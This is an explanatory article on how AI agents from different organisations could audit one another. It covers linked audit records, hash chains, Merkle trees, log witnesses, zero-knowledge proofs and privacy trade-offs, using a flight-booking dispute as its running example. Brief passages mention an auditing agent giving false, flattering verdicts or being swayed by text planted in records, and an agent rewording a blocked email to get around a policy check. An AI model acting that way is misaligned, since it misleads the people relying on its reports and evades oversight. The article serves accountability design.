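# AI agents that audit one another across organisations: shared audit records, trust in the auditing agent, and verification

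## What it means for AI agents to audit one another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and carries out that step by calling other software. Organisations increasingly let their agents hand work to agents that other organisations run, and when something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell where. One proposed remedy is mutual auditing, in which each organisation records what its own agents did in a form that others can link to their own records and check. AI agents do much of the checking. The idea borrows from financial auditing and from older research on computer networks with many owners.

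*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a flight booking. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In the example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, wants a refund, and cannot work out whose agent was at fault.

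The mistake could have happened in at least three places. The user's own agent may have left out the word "cheap". The agency's agent may have received the right request and dropped the price limit when it passed the job on. Or the airline's agent may have received a clear request and sold the wrong fare. No single log is enough to show which of these happened. The airline's log, for instance, might show only an ordinary sale of a business-class seat. Somebody has to use all the logs to compare what each agent received with what it sent on. That person also needs some reason to believe the logs, because each company would prefer the fault to lie with another.

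### The basic terms

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other firms, defines an agent as software that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools until the model or the program's own logic ends the run. A tool can be another agent, which is how chains like the one in the flight case arise. *Delegation* means handing part of a task to another agent, along with the authority to do it.

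The *auditee* is the agent or system whose conduct is being checked. An *auditing agent* is an AI agent that reads another system's audit records and reports whether that system broke a rule. *Audit records* are stored statements that an action, delegation, approval or message took place. An *audit trail* is a set of audit records linked so that a reader can reconstruct a chain of events.

The IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), which covers how programs prove their identity to one another, defines a *trust domain* as a group of systems under the same security controls and policies. These are usually one organisation's systems. The flight booking crosses the trust domains of the agency, the airline, and whoever runs the user's agent. In a *federation*, each organisation keeps its own records but lets the others link and check them.

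An auditing agent also has an owner, runs on some company's model and leaves records, so it can itself be audited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore applies the same tests of independence to audits of agents and to auditing agents.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use loosely. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can determine whether a system complied with a policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

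The distinction matters in practice because an auditor cannot make up for a system that failed to keep the right evidence. Nian and colleagues allow a verdict of "undecidable" as well as "comply" and "violate". They prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the system complied, however many other events it logged. In the flight case, if the user set a limit of €200 and no record contained that figure, an auditor could not tell from the records whether the airline's agent had exceeded it.

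Auditing also differs from live monitoring, which watches an agent at work and may stop it. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their kind of auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave real-time enforcement out of scope. A test case from Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, shows one reason to review requests afterwards. Their prototype checks requests between agents at a group of simulated universities. In this case, the attack is a single request that gathers private data from two offices to build a combined profile of a person. The software can't distinguish it from a legitimate task that needs both offices, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block legitimate work. The prototype lets the request through and flags it for later review.

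Live control and auditing support each other. Nian and colleagues report on a tool that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The tool also writes a tamper-evident record of each decision. The whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, so an organisation that already uses live control can get audit records with little extra delay.

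### Hashes and signatures

Almost every scheme for protecting audit records rests on two tools from cryptography.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a message of any length. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that share a hash. Suppose the airline's agent stored the hash of the booking request when it arrived. If the agency later produces the request it says it sent, anyone can compute the hash of that text and compare it with the stored one. If the hashes match, the two texts are the same. The airline can also show an outsider the hash without showing the request, which helps when the content is confidential.

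A *digital signature* identifies who signed a message, whereas a hash does not identify who computed it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. An agency that signed its request therefore cannot credibly deny it later, unless somebody stole its private key. Engineers call this *non-repudiation*.

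The two tools combine into a *hash chain*, in which each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The log's owner could still rebuild and re-sign everything from entry 40 onwards, so outsiders want another party to hold a recent hash from the chain.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may have been false from the start, and an event that nobody recorded leaves no hash to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a formal permission from a separate server,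 and that server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for this email. The email violates the policy even if the agent's log is signed and intact. The violation is revealed by the server's log, which the agent did not write.

### Who audits whom

The simplest arrangement is for each organisation to audit itself. It already holds the logs and need not show them to anyone, and this may be enough for finding its own bugs. Self-audit works badly for disputes, because the fault may lie in the handover between two organisations. In the flight case, all three companies could examine their own agents and honestly conclude that each had followed the instructions it received, leaving the user no closer to an answer. Kühlewind and Birkholz also point out that an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot, on its own, give a third party proof. Ghanem and Al-Bander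 put self-review at the bottom of their scale for who controls the auditor. Above it come a second team in the same reporting line and then an outside firm that the auditee pays, which they say describes most third-party audits of algorithms today. At the top is an auditor whom someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, and who has an enforceable right to see the records.

Often no central auditor has access to everyone's logs, though one would avoid the handover problem. *Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel), written well before AI agents came along, explains why. When a system has many owners, each administrator can observe and control only the local part, and the owners may be business competitors. They may withhold information out of negligence, to protect trade secrets or to cover up mistakes. The paper's example is internet routing,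 where rival network providers carry one another's traffic and, at the time, traced faults by telephoning each other. A central auditor is still possible if every party agrees on one and hands over its data, but every verdict then depends on its honesty and competence.

In the third arrangement, the organisations audit each other. In the version Haeberlen and colleagues describe, every participant signs what it sends, records its actions in a tamper-evident log, and opens that log to inspection by the others or by a third party they trust. A participant can disclose only what it needs to prove its compliance, and only to its partners. They built a working version for conventional software, PeerReview, in which machines inspect one another's logs. This arrangement looks like the most natural fit for AI agents, since the agents already belong to different companies that deal directly with one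 another. But an airline that audits an agency that sells its tickets has commercial reasons to be too lenient or unfairly harsh.

The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz allows a mixture, in which each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with, while the auditor belongs to a separate organisation.

### Why use an AI to do the reading

So far nothing requires the auditor to be an AI. The main reason to use one is volume, since agents act quickly, in large numbers, and log a great deal. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse, and delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Human auditors traditionally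 sample large volumes of records. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that assurance teams now use agents to test whole populations of records instead, and that regulators have begun to monitor the shift.

Ordinary code can check millions of entries against a fixed rule such as "no payment without prior approval", so volume alone would not justify using a language model. But many of the questions that matter in a dispute concern meaning, for example whether the agency's message fairly conveyed what the user wanted. Nian and colleagues exclude rules that depend on meaning from their framework, such as one against disclosing information that could identify a customer, because no simple check on the recorded fields can decide them. A language model can attempt these judgements but can get them wrong, a risk that applying a fixed rule to a good record avoids.

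### Three questions about any such audit

Suppose an auditing agent reads the records of the flight booking and reports that the agency was at fault. Whether to believe the report depends on the answers to three questions.

*Is the record genuine and complete?* The agency may have altered its log after the complaint came in, or the airline may never have recorded the message that would clear the agency. Cryptography is good at detecting alterations but much worse at detecting omissions.

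Even with every log intact, the auditing agent may misread the record. It may overlook the line where the price limit disappeared, or see a violation where there was none. If it runs on the same language model as the agency's agent, it may misread the request the same way that agent did.

An auditing agent can understand what happened and still give a false verdict because its owner profits from one, its training rewarded agreeable reports, or text planted in the records persuaded it to.

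Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence by whether the auditee could have altered the evidence, how many technical components the auditor and auditee share, and who controls the auditor. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. That seems right as a rule of thumb, because flawless records do not help much if the auditor has a reason to lie about them.

### How far practice has got

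Nobody has yet shown a complete system of this kind in operation. What exists is a set of drafts, prototypes and partial tools.

The document by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it lapses in March 2027 unless they renew it. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. That version requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but as Zhao points out, a requirement in such a draft applies only to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty. The EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for one group of uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The relevant article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

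Nguyen and Husain's prototype runs all eight of its organisations inside one process on one computer. They write to one shared log, whereas a real federation would have a log for each organisation. The prototype has no hardware-backed proof of what software is running and no public log of certificates. Its main result is about blocking attacks rather than auditing. The share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80% across the eleven kinds that the authors tested in every configuration.

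There is even less evidence about whole audits. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and they acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end audit themselves. They list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each holds only a partial trace. Even the first step, linking the parties' records, is unfinished. When an agent from one company calls a tool at another, both companies may produce signed evidence of the same call. Microsoft's *Cross org policy federation* (2026), a proposed design for its open-source toolkit for governing agents, lists the lack of a specified way to link the two cryptographically as an unsolved problem.

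## How records from separate systems are joined into one trail

An auditor can follow a job from one company to the next only if the companies' records refer to each other, and most logs do not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents get permission to act, describes a typical case. A person's request passes through a coordinating agent, a sub-agent and a retrieval agent before a tool writes to a database. Each has a valid identity, but nothing preserves the chain from the write back to the request. The survey cites a 2026 poll by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists a related threat, in which the tools involved are split across different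 agents' traces and no single view shows the whole chain.

The September 2026 draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz proposes a way to keep the chain intact across companies.

### Who writes which record

The draft distinguishes users, agents, and the services or tools that agents call. Each records its own behaviour, with no central observer. This limits how much anyone has to trust a single recorder, because comparing its records with those of other parties can expose false ones.

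There are four types of record:

- An *interaction record* captures what passed between a person and an agent, such as prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. Conversation between two agents also counts.
- An *action record* captures something that happened in a system, such as a sale, at the point where it took effect.
- A *delegation record* shows who gave authority to whom, for what task and with what limits.
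- An *authorization transition record* captures a change in what an agent may do, for instance when a user approves a new permission or an old one expires. In sequence, these records let an auditor work out what the agent had permission to do at any moment.

The sample records in the draft show, probably by accident, why the last type matters. They all carry the same identifier, as if they came from one run. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the record lists write access among its permissions. In another, the user approves write access to the calendar at 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples only to illustrate the format, but an auditor who read them as one run would have to report that the agent used a permission two minutes before the user granted it. The action record alone would not reveal this problem.

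The draft is slightly inconsistent about who writes action records. In its overview, the agent writes them and services write a separate "service record", but the later list of record types omits service records. The service's version is more useful in a dispute because it should reflect the request as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it.

### The context that travels with a request

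Each request carries a small set of identifiers, called the *audit context*, so that records on different companies' machines can be linked. Each participant includes these identifiers in its own records and passes them on with any further request it makes.

Every record that stems from one user request has the same *trace identifier*. The *parent identifier* names the event that directly led to the current one. The *delegation chain* lists, in order, everyone who has handled the job. Participants may add names but may not remove or reorder earlier ones. The context also identifies who is acting, on whose behalf, and under which permissions. Agents could send all this in the headers of an ordinary web request or inside the access token they present to a service. The token also holds a separate, cryptographically protected version of the delegation chain. The draft lists reconciling the two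 versions as future work.

The trace identifier groups the records, and the parent identifiers put them in causal order. Suppose the agency's agent sent the airline two requests in the same minute, one with a price limit and one without. Both would carry the same trace identifier, and the companies' clocks might differ by more than the time between the requests, but the parent identifier in the airline's record would show which request led to the sale.

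These identifiers make a central matching service unnecessary, but every participant has to use them in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes "whoever operates the orchestration layer" (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations. That works when one firm coordinates everything. In the flight case no one does, because the user's agent chose the agency and the agency's agent chose the airline.

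### The flight booking, record by record

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not work their flight example through. With invented details and a limit of €200, the records might look like this, all under one trace identifier:

| Record | Written by | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | User's app | Interaction | None | "Book me a cheap flight, €200 at most" |
| U2 | User's agent | Delegation | U1 | To the agency's agent: book one flight, limit €200 |
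| G1 | Agency's agent | Interaction | U2 | Request received: one flight, limit €200 |
| G2 | Agency's agent | Delegation | G1 | To the airline's agent: book one flight, no limit |
| L1 | Airline's booking service | Action | G2 | Request received: one flight, no limit. Sold: business class, no cancellation, €640 |

An auditor can start at L1, the airline's record, and work backwards. L1 shows a €640 ticket sale and a request with no price limit. The agency's record G2 has no limit either, but G1 shows that the agency had received one, so the limit disappeared inside the agency, between G1 and G2. The fault would lie with the user's agent if U2 and G1 had both lacked the limit, or with the airline if L1 had shown a €200 limit beside the €640 fare.

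The case against the agency depends heavily on G1, which the agency has less reason to keep than any other company involved. U2 contains only what the user's agent reported sending, and the agent might have logged the limit but left it out of the message. Without G1, the agency could reply that the limit never arrived, and the auditor would need something like a signed receipt from the agency.

If the delegation records and logged requests described the task but had no field for limits, the auditor could still tell from U1 and L1 that the user set a €200 limit and paid €640. But any of the three companies' agents could have lost or ignored the limit, and the records would not show which. The user could prove that something went wrong but would not know whom to ask for a refund. It would be easy to leave out spending limits by mistake, since the draft's sample delegation record has a field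 for constraints but lists only an expiry time in it.

### What the records have to contain

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that the records must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict. They derive these conditions from what the auditor must state in the verdict: what was done, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and why anyone should trust the evidence.

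| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the flight records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The airline logs the sale but not the fare |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The agency leaves out a first, failed attempt to book economy |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | No record contains the price limit |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The airline's record does not lead back beyond its own agent |
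| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The agency can edit its log without anyone noticing |

Nian and colleagues attach measures to each dimension. For the first, *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the records, and *record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. Suppose that each of the five steps in the flight case needs four fields, and that every record lacks the price limit. Coverage is then 100% and fidelity 75%, but the records cannot settle the dispute. A separate measure, the share of rules for which the records are enough to determine compliance, would reveal the problem.

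Lifecycle coverage concerns the steps around an action. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. A log that contains only the final email does not show whether the agent was working properly or finding a way around the policy. The paper notes that its measure cannot distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Telling them apart might require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

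Their result on missing fields concerns a rule π, the set F of fields needed to decide it, and the set S of steps whose records could help. If some field in F is missing from the surviving records of every step in S, then π is undecidable. The proof is that deciding π requires recovering every field in F from those records, and the missing field appears in none of them.

By the paper's own account, this is not a deep result, and it is close to true by definition. It matters in practice because whoever designs the log chooses its fields before anything has gone wrong, and omitting one field disables every rule that needs it in every later run. If the missing field left no trace, later analysis cannot restore it.

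The reverse does not hold, because a field can be present in one record and missing from another that the auditor needs. In the flight example, if the handovers omit the price limit, U1 still contains the €200. The auditor can then decide whether the user got what they asked for, but not who lost the limit. The auditor can assign blame only if the limit appears in the records of every handover. Designers therefore have to guess which of a user's wishes might later be disputed. Price is an obvious candidate, but whether the user minds a six-hour layover is less obvious.

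The interception tool that Nian and colleagues tested records each call with its arguments, its output and the policy decision. It also records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit context would supply that chain.

### A competing format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) starts from the log of a single agent. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the kind of action, its outcome, and the hash of the previous record. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. Sharif added it in the August 2026 version because a log written entirely after the actions could meet the first version's requirements without proving that any check came first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft now requires a record before an agent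 delegates, moves money or changes anything in an outside system.

Both formats have a parent field. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's format, it identifies the event that caused the current one, which may have happened at another company, while Sharif's uses it for the previous entry in the same session's log. No identifier is shared across several companies' logs, and Sharif suggests aligning the logs by the timestamps of their delegation records. In the flight case, an auditor might have three well-protected chains and would have to match them by agent name, time and the hash of the task description.

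Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, so a delegation record contains only a hash of the task and an optional list of constraints. Comparing the hashes would not help much, because the agency would have reworded the request for the airline even if it had done its job perfectly, and any rewording changes the hash. The missing €200 could show up in the delegation records only in the list of constraints.

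The two designs could work together. Under Sharif's format, software should preserve unfamiliar fields in the detailed part of a record, so a company could put a shared trace identifier there. Neither design is a standard yet. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and the current version expires on 19 February 2027. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft uses placeholder field names and lists the record formats as possible future work. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review of agent standards, concludes that both companies' audit systems must produce consistent, cross-referenced records of a delegation. It found that no single standard for this had been widely adopted.

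### A package that already runs

PyPI's *Federated Agent Audit* page describes working open-source software for a narrower problem, tracing what agents send to each other. PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed version 0.3.0 of the package in June 2026. Software beside each agent inspects the raw content, then sends a central auditor only hashes, pseudonyms and descriptive data with some random noise added. The auditor looks for leaks that result from several agents' combined actions. For example, a personnel agent may have permission to share a salary with a summarising agent, which may have permission to send summaries to an outside partner. The salary could then leave the company without either agent breaking its own rules.

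The developers tested the package on 33 scenarios, 19 with leaks and 14 without. With no noise, it classified them all correctly. With the full privacy protection, it caught 89% of the leaks (about 17 of the 19) and correctly cleared about 93% of the harmless cases. When the developers instead added noise by randomly changing the subject areas attached to the data, false links appeared everywhere, and the package cleared only about 17% of the harmless cases.

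The developers measured these figures themselves on a small set of their own scenarios. The figures are still a useful measure of how much privacy protection hinders an auditor. Results hardly changed across the three noise levels they tested, which suggests that the method of protection can matter more than the amount of noise.

The package would not resolve the flight case, because it checks for information that was shared too widely, but in that case the price limit was not passed on far enough. It also relies on a central auditor and on every participant running compatible software alongside its agents.

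### What linked records reveal about customers

Anyone who sees the identifiers that help an auditor can also learn from them. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the outgoing context reveals to another organisation that a larger workflow exists, roughly how big it is, how it is structured, and who took part earlier. In the flight case, the airline could learn which customers the agency serves, and an airline that also sells tickets directly could use that information. Over many bookings, a shared identifier would also let companies follow one person from service to service. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts and scout out targets.

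They suggest several remedies, but most of them also take something away from the auditor.

One option is to register only a hash of each record in a shared log and keep the content private. Similarly, in Nguyen and Husain's design, the receiving organisation logs the requesting agent, the model, the tool and the time, but stores the arguments of the call only as a hash. An auditor then depends on the company to produce the content. If the company has deleted it, the hash proves little more than that a record existed. Sharif's draft deliberately allows this when people exercise their legal right to erasure. The company destroys the content and leaves a marker in the chain, optionally with a fingerprint of the deleted content.

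Hashing also gives weak protection to short values. A competitor who wanted to learn a hashed price limit could hash every plausible amount and look for a match. Adding a random number before hashing prevents this, but the auditor then needs the random number too. Even a hash on its own in a shared log reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

A second remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same chain of events. With these *pairwise identifiers*, an airline and a hotel could not compare identifiers to discover that they had served the same traveller, but an auditor could not match their records that way either unless somebody kept a table of which identifiers belonged together. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for cases where nobody needs to link the records, so it is of little use for the handovers that an audit examines. A related method replaces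 the delegation chain at a company's border with a code that only that company can translate. If the agency did this, the company at fault would control whether anyone could follow the trail past it.

The third option is to encrypt the identifiers, or the outputs of tools, so that only a named auditor can read them. The other companies can then no longer check the verdict against the full records, and they have to agree on an auditor before anything goes wrong. For disputes between companies, this still looks like the best of the three options, because the auditor can read the whole trail. But it partly brings back the single trusted auditor that mutual auditing was supposed to make unnecessary.

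### Reaching a verdict when nobody sees everything

Ideally, the companies could reach a joint verdict without any company or auditor holding the complete record. Nian and colleagues list how to do this as an open problem. Separate verdicts from each company are not enough, because in the flight case the verdict that mattered would come from the agency, which has a reason to lie. Work from 2026 has made progress on easier versions of the problem.

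*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) produces a single verdict on a chain of agents, but its verifier needs all the evidence. In the paper's example, an insurance claim, a doctor opens a case, one agent orders a test, a second reports the result and a third submits the claim. The software hashes each event and each link between two events, so that nobody can attach a lab result to a different order without being detected. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until a single hash represents the whole case. A verifier can later recompute this hash offline and compare it with a trusted copy. The verifier also checks that the case contains the required events and links in the required order.

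The second check catches problems that the hashes cannot. In one test, Alshammari and Bahsi left out the lab result before computing any hashes. Every hash matched, but the verifier rejected the claim because the rules required a lab result. In the main test set, the verifier accepted the one valid case and rejected all 13 altered ones, each time including the right problem among its reasons. The evidence was synthetic and covered one kind of workflow. Verifiers also need to agree on the rules, since different rules could lead to different verdicts on the same evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi leave verification with less disclosure to future work.

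*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that an auditor who has only some of the records should still be able to work out a bound on what the agents did, and that each added record should tighten it. Each record therefore has to make sense on its own and identify its parents, children and siblings, even if those records can't be produced. If the agency hands over nothing, the airline's record L1 still names G2 as its parent, so the auditor knows that G2 is missing. However, the context of Kühlewind and Birkholz refers only to earlier records. If the airline withheld L1, no other record would name it, although G2 would show that the agency had sent the airline a request.

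This approach has two weaknesses. The bound depends on the records behind it, so one false record can put it in the wrong place. Records that can be understood on their own also contain more information about everyone involved, which the privacy measures are meant to prevent.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) comes closest to a method for checking data without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the flight case, the airline could use one to prove that the confidential fare it charged the agency was at most €200.

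The method starts with a *commitment*, C = vG + rH, which fixes a secret value v without revealing it. Here r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Given a public limit L, anyone can compute LG − C, which is a commitment to the difference L − v. The prover then shows that this hidden difference lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. If v were above the limit, the difference would be negative, and the proof would fail because the arithmetic turns small negative numbers into enormous positive ones, far outside the allowed range. In Gopalakrishna's system, making such a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0.

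Companies could check a numerical rule along a delegation without pooling their records by chaining such proofs, one for each handover. But each proof covers only the number that the prover committed to, so an airline that committed to €180 and charged €640 could still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna proposes tying the proof to hardware-backed evidence of which program read the number from the company's system, but has so far tested this only against a mock authority for that evidence. The design also needs someone trusted to define the rules, because an agent that wrote its own could set the limit far too high. A governance team can define them within one firm, but three companies in a dispute would first have to agree on who should.

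Text can sometimes be traced to the agent that wrote it even when the logs are lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the right keys can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82–87% of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it correctly attributed 21–25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. The signal can help establish who wrote the request without a limit, but it can't show whether a rule was broken, and rival companies would all have to build it into their agents beforehand.

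### Refusal and collusion

Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the airline kept no record L1, the auditor would still have the ticket and the agency's account of its request. These would establish what the airline sold but not what request it received, so the airline could say that the agency had asked for business class. A company that expects to lose a dispute therefore gains from keeping poor records, unless its contracts count a missing record against it.

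Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records for agents with independently certified identities. This stops the agent from leaving things out, but not the company, which may also run the gateway.

The other acknowledged gap is collusion between the operators in every role. If they all agree on a false story, their records will match. This seems unlikely in the flight case, because each company would rather blame another. Collusion becomes easier when one company fills several roles, which the draft permits. A travel group that supplied the user's agent, owned the agency and ran the airline could write all five records itself, and the user would have only their memory of what they asked for.

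## How tampering and gaps in the records are detected

In the flight example, the case against the agency depended on G1, the agency's own record that it had received the €200 limit. If the agency could delete the limit from G1 after the complaint, an auditor who followed the links between the records would reach the wrong verdict. Cryptography can expose such an edit, but no single technique detects every kind of tampering.

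### Hash chains and Merkle trees

With a hash chain, the agency could still hide an edit to G1 by rebuilding and re-signing every later entry. Only someone who had kept a hash from before the rewrite could detect it. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) makes a similar point about records that a company signs one by one and keeps in ordinary storage. An outsider can verify each record but cannot tell an honest archive from one whose owner deleted unfavourable records.

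Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 40 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an auditor who holds the latest hash has to work through all 999,960 later entries. A *Merkle tree*, which Alshammari and Bahsi use to reduce an insurance case to one hash, cuts this to about 20 hashes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines the hash of a tree recursively. The hash of a single record d is H(0 ‖ d), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A longer list is split in two, with the number of records in the left part being the largest power of two smaller than the total. Its hash is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), where left and right are the hashes of the two parts. The 0 and the 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

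With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose this is the agency's log and G1 is the third record. An auditor already holds the root. To prove that G1 is in the log, the agency hands over G1 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

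1. Hash G1 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the agency has changed one character of G1, the result will not match. This check uses an *inclusion proof*, which gives the auditor three hashes that together cover the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes with the common hash function SHA-256.

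A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Say the auditor stored the root, the hash of h1234 and h56, when the log had six records. The agency now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor checks that the first two give the old root and that all three give the new one. If the agency had edited G1 in the meantime, h1234 would have changed, and the agency could not find hashes that produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit on the proof's length, which works out at 21 hashes for a million records.

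### One log with two histories

These proofs assume that everyone holds the same root. The agency could keep two trees, one with the limit in G1 and one without, and show the first to the user's auditor and the second to the airline's. Both trees would grow correctly, and both auditors' checks would succeed. Engineers call this *equivocation* or a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues concede that their design does not prevent it, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

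The usual remedy is a *log witness*, an outside party that countersigns the state of the log. The operator sends the witness a checkpoint. The sample checkpoint in the *tlog cosignature* specification contains the log's name, size and root hash, followed by signatures. The witness signs a new checkpoint only if it receives a valid consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed for that log. According to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an article by transparency.dev, a group that develops such logs, one witness is enough to prove that a log only grows. Ruling out a split view takes several witnesses, and auditors can require signatures from a minimum number of them.

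That minimum should be more than half of the witnesses. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of 8, two conflicting checkpoints would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. With a minimum of 11, at least seven witnesses would have to cheat.

The arithmetic works only if the auditors draw on the same pool of witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, if two parties trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. Companies in a federation would therefore have to agree on some shared witnesses before a dispute arises. This should be easier than agreeing on a shared auditor, because the witnesses never see the records.

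Few witnesses exist so far. transparency.dev counted 15 small dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitness, held by custodians around the world. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the 15 devices provide little more independence than a single witness would. The same team also runs witnesses in the cloud, which transparency.dev lists as test versions, with the production service still in preparation.

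### Web certificates as the precedent

The best-established use of these techniques is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority mistakenly signs a certificate for an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. This makes the mistake hard to hide, though it does not prevent it. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed timestamp. If the operator cannot later produce an inclusion proof for that certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

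The scheme's handling of omissions may be its most useful part for agents. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually reject any certificate that is not in a log, so an authority could not sell a certificate it had left out. An airline could likewise refuse any booking request that came without proof of registration, so the agency could not sell the ticket without registering its request. This would secure G2. To secure G1 as well, the user's agent would have to demand proof that the agency had registered what it received.

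The version by Laurie and colleagues formally replaced the original specification, but the IETF classes it as experimental, and operators have moved toward a different design. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, reports in *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* that it no longer runs logs with the original interface and that its two production logs use a newer design called static-ct.

Two differences limit the comparison. Certificates are already public, whereas a booking agency's records contain customers' details. A bank also knows which certificates it requested, so it can easily recognise a false one, but someone reading an agency's log may have no independent way to know what it should contain.

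### Receipts for any signed statement

The IETF has since generalised the approach under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. It became a standards-track document in June 2026 and has IETF consensus, which the drafts on agents' audit records do not. Henk Birkholz also co-wrote the audit architecture that the flight example comes from, which relies on SCITT for its transparency log.

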